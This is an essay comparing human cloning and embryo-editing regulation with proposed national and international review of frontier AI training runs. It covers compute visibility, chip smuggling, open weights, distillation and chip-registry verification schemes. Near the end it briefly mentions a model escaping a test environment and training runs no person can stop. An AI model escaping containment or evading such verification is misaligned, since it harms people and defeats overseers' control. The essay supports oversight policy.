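Mother Jones reported in 1998 that Jamie Grifo, who tested embryos for inherited disease, paid for his research with fees from the fertility clinic he ran. John Gearhart, a stem cell researcher at Johns Hopkins, had a licensing agreement with the company Geron, which also funded James Thomson. NIH had other scientists review the proposals it received, turned down about 70% of them, and expected researchers to publish their results. Clinics and companies could skip both review and publication, and critics said Congress had handed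 oversight to them.

Advanced Cell Technology, a private company in Massachusetts, made the announcement that came a day before the Lords debated Britain's emergency cloning bill. Its executives gave their own account in Scientific American's *The First Human Cloned Embryo*. In early 2001 they consulted an ethics board of outside lawyers, ethicists and fertility specialists that the company had assembled in 1999. The board considered five issues and recommended going ahead. The company then advertised around Boston for egg donors aged 24 to 32 who already had a child.

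The company used 71 eggs from seven women. The scientists got the best results from eight eggs that they injected with whole cells from the ovary. Two of these began to divide, and one embryo reached at least six cells before it stopped. The experiment failed by the company's own standard, because it had wanted blastocysts to take stem cells from.

No federal law required the company to get permission to clone an embryo. It took advice from a board it had chosen and could have ignored that advice. A frontier developer with a voluntary safety committee is in much the same position.

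Before the experiment became public, the company had also won $1.8 million from a Commerce Department programme, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Human-Cloning Firm Received Federal Aid*. The money was reportedly for reprogramming adult cells, not cloning. The Dickey-Wicker Amendment does not cover the Commerce Department's budget anyway.

California went further and replaced the missing federal money with its own. In November 2004, 59% of its voters approved Proposition 71, which let the state borrow $3 billion for stem cell research, gave priority to work that could not get federal funding, and wrote a right to do such research into the state constitution. It also barred the use of the money for reproductive cloning. Lawsuits kept the state from selling the main bonds until 2007. Many members of the programme's 29-person board came from institutions that could apply for its grants,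 which was a poor arrangement for a board meant to supervise those institutions.

A state used its own money to get around a federal restriction on embryo research. States have so far been stricter than the federal government on AI, and no state would need to pay a frontier developer to train a model.

### The FDA's claim over cloning

After Dolly, several people said they would clone a baby. Congress passed no law against it, but early in 1998 the FDA announced that cloning a human being already needed its permission. Price (1998) pointed out in *Does the FDA Have Authority to Regulate Human Cloning?* that the agency had not named the provision of law that gave it this power.

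The FDA's *Letter about Human Cloning* (1998) told university review boards that anyone who wanted to use cloning to create a human being had to submit the kind of application that a company submits before testing a new drug on people. The FDA could block any study that exposed people to an unreasonable risk. Because it thought the main safety questions were unresolved, it said in advance that it would refuse such applications, which turned the review process into a ban.

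The legal argument was plausible but stretched. American law treats anything meant to affect the structure or function of the body as a drug, and the FDA had regulated gene therapy for years. A transplanted nucleus carries nearly all of a person's genes, so one could treat it as a very large gene therapy. But gene therapy is given to an existing patient, whereas cloning creates a new person. The FDA also had no mandate to decide whether cloning was wrong. Zoon (2001), who ran the FDA's centre for biological products, told Congress that the agency's role was scientific and did not cover the ethical questions. The stated reason for the ban would therefore disappear if cloning became safe.

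The FDA's *Therapeutic Cloning and Genome Modification* explains that creating a cloned embryo for research with private money remains legal in the United States. The agency claims authority only once somebody plans to start a pregnancy, so its oversight is closer to a review before an AI model's release than to an HFEA licence.

The FDA used this authority in 2001 against the Raelians, a religious group whose company, Clonaid, had promised to clone a dead baby for his parents. Officials visited its supposedly secret laboratory and told the chief scientist, Brigitte Boisselier, to stop. She thought she could win in court but said she would move the cloning to another country, according to CNN's *FDA Raids Raelian Cloning Lab* (2001). Hamilton College's *Doctor Won't Try Human Cloning for Now* (2001) cites the FDA as reporting that she had agreed not to attempt cloning until the legal question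 was settled. By August, Clonaid was working from the Bahamas, according to California Healthline's *Scientists Tell NAS They Will Proceed with Human Cloning*.

### The declaration of 2005

A treaty could have stopped researchers from avoiding national rules by working abroad. Almost every government opposed reproductive cloning, and in 2001 the United Nations General Assembly agreed to start work on a convention against it. The Assembly in the end adopted only a non-binding declaration, on March 8, 2005, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Fewer than half of the UN's 191 members voted for it.

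The United Nations (2005) record of the debate shows how the treaty failed. One group of countries wanted to ban all human cloning, including the creation of embryos for research. The declaration called for a ban on all forms of human cloning "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life", and opponents feared this covered research. The United States, Germany and Italy voted for it. Britain, China, France, Japan and South Korea voted against, and several of them said the declaration would not change what they allowed. Britain's representative blamed the treaty's failure on countries that would not accept other states' right to permit research under strict control, while Costa Rica's representative blamed the small group that had rejected any mention of human life.

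Norway banned both kinds of cloning at home but still voted against the text because it lacked consensus. South Africa abstained and called the wording deliberately ambiguous. Governments could all have agreed to ban cloned babies, but those that wanted a wider ban would not accept the narrower one. The same could easily happen with AI. Most governments might agree to forbid a frontier training run that no person can stop, but fewer would sign a treaty that also limited ordinary commercial models.

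### Choosing a country

In April 2016, a boy became the first baby born through one form of mitochondrial replacement. His mother carried a fatal disease in her mitochondria, the small structures that supply a cell with energy and have a little DNA of their own. John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, moved the chromosomes from her egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, then fertilised that egg.

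Zhang made the embryo in the United States and had a clinic in Mexico transfer it to the mother's womb. Gizmodo explained that American rules prevented the transfer, while Mexican rules interfered with making such an embryo there.

In the United States, the obstacle was another funding rider. Since December 2015 Congress has forbidden the FDA to spend money on accepting applications for trials that use embryos with heritable genetic changes. No trial may start without an application in effect, so the FDA cannot approve such a trial, however safe it looks. In its letter to Zhang, the FDA (2017) said that this research could not legally take place in the United States and that he had also broken the rules on exporting the embryo. It added that he was still advertising the technique, although he had promised not to use it in the country without permission. He told Gizmodo the technique might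 cost up to $100,000. The FDA asked how he would correct the violation but announced no penalty.

Companies that want to edit the genes of embryos have also considered working abroad. In 2025 Bootstrap Bio planned human trials in Honduras, according to a Bloomberg report reposted by Jewish World Review, although it is unclear whether they would involve embryos. Another company, Preventive, was looking at other jurisdictions, possibly the United Arab Emirates, according to Katherine Long of the *Wall Street Journal* in KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies*. Preventive's founder says the company won't bring a baby to term until research shows the technique is safe.

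Moving abroad has been difficult. 凤凰网's *OpenAI奥尔特曼参投，“设计婴儿”是一门怎样的生意？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report, says that Bootstrap closed because it couldn't raise more money, and that Manhattan Genomics broke up after its founders quarrelled over where to operate. Manhattan had just announced a team of advisers that included a pioneer of "three-parent" IVF, according to a WIRED report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society. One of its founders has since started Origin Genomics, and *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that the company was testing its technology on cells in New York. Preventive has raised nearly $30 million from investors including Sam Altman of OpenAI. None of these companies is known to have produced a baby.

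Some tools come with contractual restrictions on their use. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that the Broad Institute, which licenses several of the best gene-editing methods, forbids licensees to use them to alter human embryos for reproduction or otherwise change the human germline. A licensee that moves to Honduras is still bound by its contract, though the patent holder may find it hard to enforce there. Sellers of AI chips could write similar terms into their contracts.

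### Why nobody has confirmed a cloned baby

In December 2002 Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned girl, but it never produced evidence. Michael Guillen, the journalist it had brought in to arrange DNA tests, gave up within weeks because he had no access to the family. The newspaper Dawn quoted him calling the claim a possible "elaborate hoax". Nobody has confirmed a cloned human birth since.

Law made reproductive cloning more expensive and inconvenient without making it impossible. Many countries ban it, and the FDA's visit probably delayed Clonaid, but the group soon had a base in the Bahamas, and many other countries had no ban.

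Professional norms mattered more, because they kept people with the right skills from taking part. Advanced Cell Technology's executives supported a restriction on reproductive cloning and objected when people who wanted to clone babies described their plans as "therapeutic". Norms have limits too, since He Jiankui found people to help him edit embryos even though most of his profession condemned the idea.

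He Jiankui's case is useful to compare with cloning because gene editing is much easier. The twins he edited as embryos were born only six years after scientists first described CRISPR as a gene-editing tool, whereas nobody has confirmed a cloned baby almost thirty years after Dolly. Both fields had rules and a strong professional taboo, so the difference in difficulty probably explains much of the difference in outcome.

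Dolly was born after 276 failed attempts, as Zoon told Congress, and later clones of other animals often had abnormalities. In 2018 a Chinese team reported cloning monkeys, which are much closer to humans. Using cells from adult monkeys, the team placed 181 embryos in 42 females. Two infants were born, and both soon died. Using cells from a fetus, it got two healthy infants from 79 embryos in 21 females. If a human project needed 181 embryos and each donor supplied ten eggs, it would need 19 donors even if every egg yielded an embryo. It would then need 42 women to carry the embryos, and few doctors could arrange all of that in secret.

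The early steps of human cloning have become easier. In 2013 scientists in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, which Advanced Cell Technology had failed to do. Demand has not grown similarly. Boisselier claimed it was huge, and Clonaid had 50 volunteers to carry a clone, but an infertile couple can usually have a child with donated eggs or sperm, and a clone of a dead child would be a different person. Demand for embryo editing to prevent disease is also small. Undark cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than a dozen US births a year involve parents who would pass on one of 19 genetic disorders to every embryo.

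The most likely explanation is that cloning was difficult, few people wanted it, and the scientists best able to do it refused. The law helped a little. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to restrain AI by the same means, because a great many people want it and the most capable engineers are already building it.

### AI computing is easier to see

A regulator has one large advantage in AI, which is that frontier training runs are harder to hide than embryo research. Advanced Cell Technology's embryos were too small to see without a microscope, and a laboratory could keep all of them in one incubator. A frontier training run needs a building full of chips. One of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and the cooling. If the 100,000 chips in the Larkfield example were similar, they would draw about 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 American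 homes use. The electricity company and whoever approved the construction know about such a building, and a satellite can photograph it.

The supply of chips is also unusually concentrated. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares it with the supply of nuclear equipment. Each controlled nuclear good that could also have civilian uses has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Belfield thinks international rules could concentrate on five to ten companies.

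Belfield said that his proposals depend on frontier runs staying very large, and that they become less attractive if developers find much more efficient methods or learn to spread a run over distant sites. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models already fell below the American thresholds. At the speed assumed for Larkfield's chips, 5,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, in 58 days. They would draw about 7 megawatts, which is not unusual for a commercial data centre.

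### Chips and models cross borders

Buyers have evaded American chip controls for years. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China during 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because little was known about where the chips went. The central estimate exceeds Larkfield's entire supply, although the smuggled chips went to many buyers and most were probably never in one place.

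In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors alleged that others in the network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. At roughly $30,000 each, $160 million buys about 5,000 chips, enough for the two-month run described above if one buyer had held them all. A developer may not need smugglers, since it can rent chips in a third country over the internet.

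A finished model is easier to move than a chip. A cloned embryo in the Bahamas would have had no effect on a clinic in London, but anybody can download a model whose developer has published its weights, wherever it was trained. These open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated in early December that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind and the leading American one about six. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cyberattack and defence at six to seven months. Refusing one company's training run might therefore delay public access to a dangerous ability by only half a year.

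Developers can also imitate a closed model by training on its answers, a practice called distillation. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. How much the companies depend on it is disputed. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reported that an American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several.

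The incentives are also much stronger for AI. Preventive's $30 million would pay for less than a fifth of the $167 million training run described earlier, and a leading developer runs several such projects. Governments had no use for a cloned baby, but they want models that can find security flaws, write military software and analyse intelligence. A government that reviews training runs may therefore also be among the customers most eager to buy the applicants' models.

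### Checking training in another country

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support international work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Most proposals for verifying an agreement to pace development start with the chips.

Belfield describes a gradual sequence in which a government would first require companies to give notice of a frontier run, then to submit a risk assessment, and eventually to get approval. Auditors would receive anonymous reports on how the largest data centres used their chips. They might also send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. If a chip that was supposed to be idle did not solve it in time, it might be busy with an undeclared run. This method would show the auditor whether a chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

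An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would then check whether each country was enforcing its rules. Each advanced chip would have an identity number in a registry, and inspectors would visit at random to check that the chips were where their owners said. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and 10,000 have disappeared. If inspectors check 300 chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Inspectors would need to work quickly, because in ten weeks the missing chips could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. This method would not find chips that were never registered, so manufacturers would have to register each one before selling it.

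Under Belfield's plan, a country could import the best chips only if it joined and kept the rules. The cloning negotiations had no such incentive, because nobody at the United Nations in 2005 could withhold anything from a country that voted no. The incentive would weaken as China improved its own chips, and the United States has not been consistent about withholding American ones. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips, which smugglers had been shipping illegally, to approved customers in China.

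Inspectors would also need a way to protect secrets, because no government will let foreigners study its best models or walk freely around a military data centre. They could more realistically start by counting chips and checking whether they are in use, which reveals less than reading code. Each country's own reviewers could judge particular models, while foreign inspectors confirmed only that each large run had been reviewed.

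### Would review send the work abroad?

The most common objection to national review is that training would move to countries that don't require it. American companies would lose their lead, and developers elsewhere would release the same models without review.

Embryo research gives some support to the concern that restrictions push work abroad. American stem cell scientists turned to foreign partners when federal money was restricted, and Zhang needed only a clinic in Mexico. But a frontier developer can't move as easily as a fertility doctor, because it would need land, power, thousands of chips and the engineers to run them. It could build its next data centre abroad, and in 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt project in the United Arab Emirates. Such a project still depends on American chips, so the Commerce Department could make review of large training runs a condition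 of the export licence.

A review law can also apply to the company or the product. Britain's embryo rules apply to work in Britain, but Congress could cover an American developer's runs anywhere in the world and any model that a foreign company wanted to sell in the United States. NIH did something similar when it asked how a private laboratory had obtained its cell lines. A sales condition would not cover a foreign developer that published its weights for free, which is a serious gap while the best downloadable models are Chinese.

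Lifland and colleagues answer the argument about China differently. They say slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to distil and worse methods to steal. They would start with national rules and then try to extend them to other countries. How much Chinese developers would slow depends on how much of their progress comes from distillation, which is disputed. They would slow considerably if it is the main source, but would catch up if it is one of several.

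If every American run started four months late and Chinese developers carried on as before, a three-month American lead would become a one-month deficit. This is a strong argument against a slow review that blocks everything until it has finished, but a much weaker one against a review that developers can go through while they prepare, as Larkfield did.

The objection that review would help competitors who are not subject to it hardly applies to security requirements. A reviewer that makes a company protect its weights before training also protects the company's lead, because a competitor that steals a model catches up at once. The United States would also benefit from better isolation of test environments, because an American model that escapes one is likely to damage American systems first. Both conditions would be sensible even without agreement from any other country.
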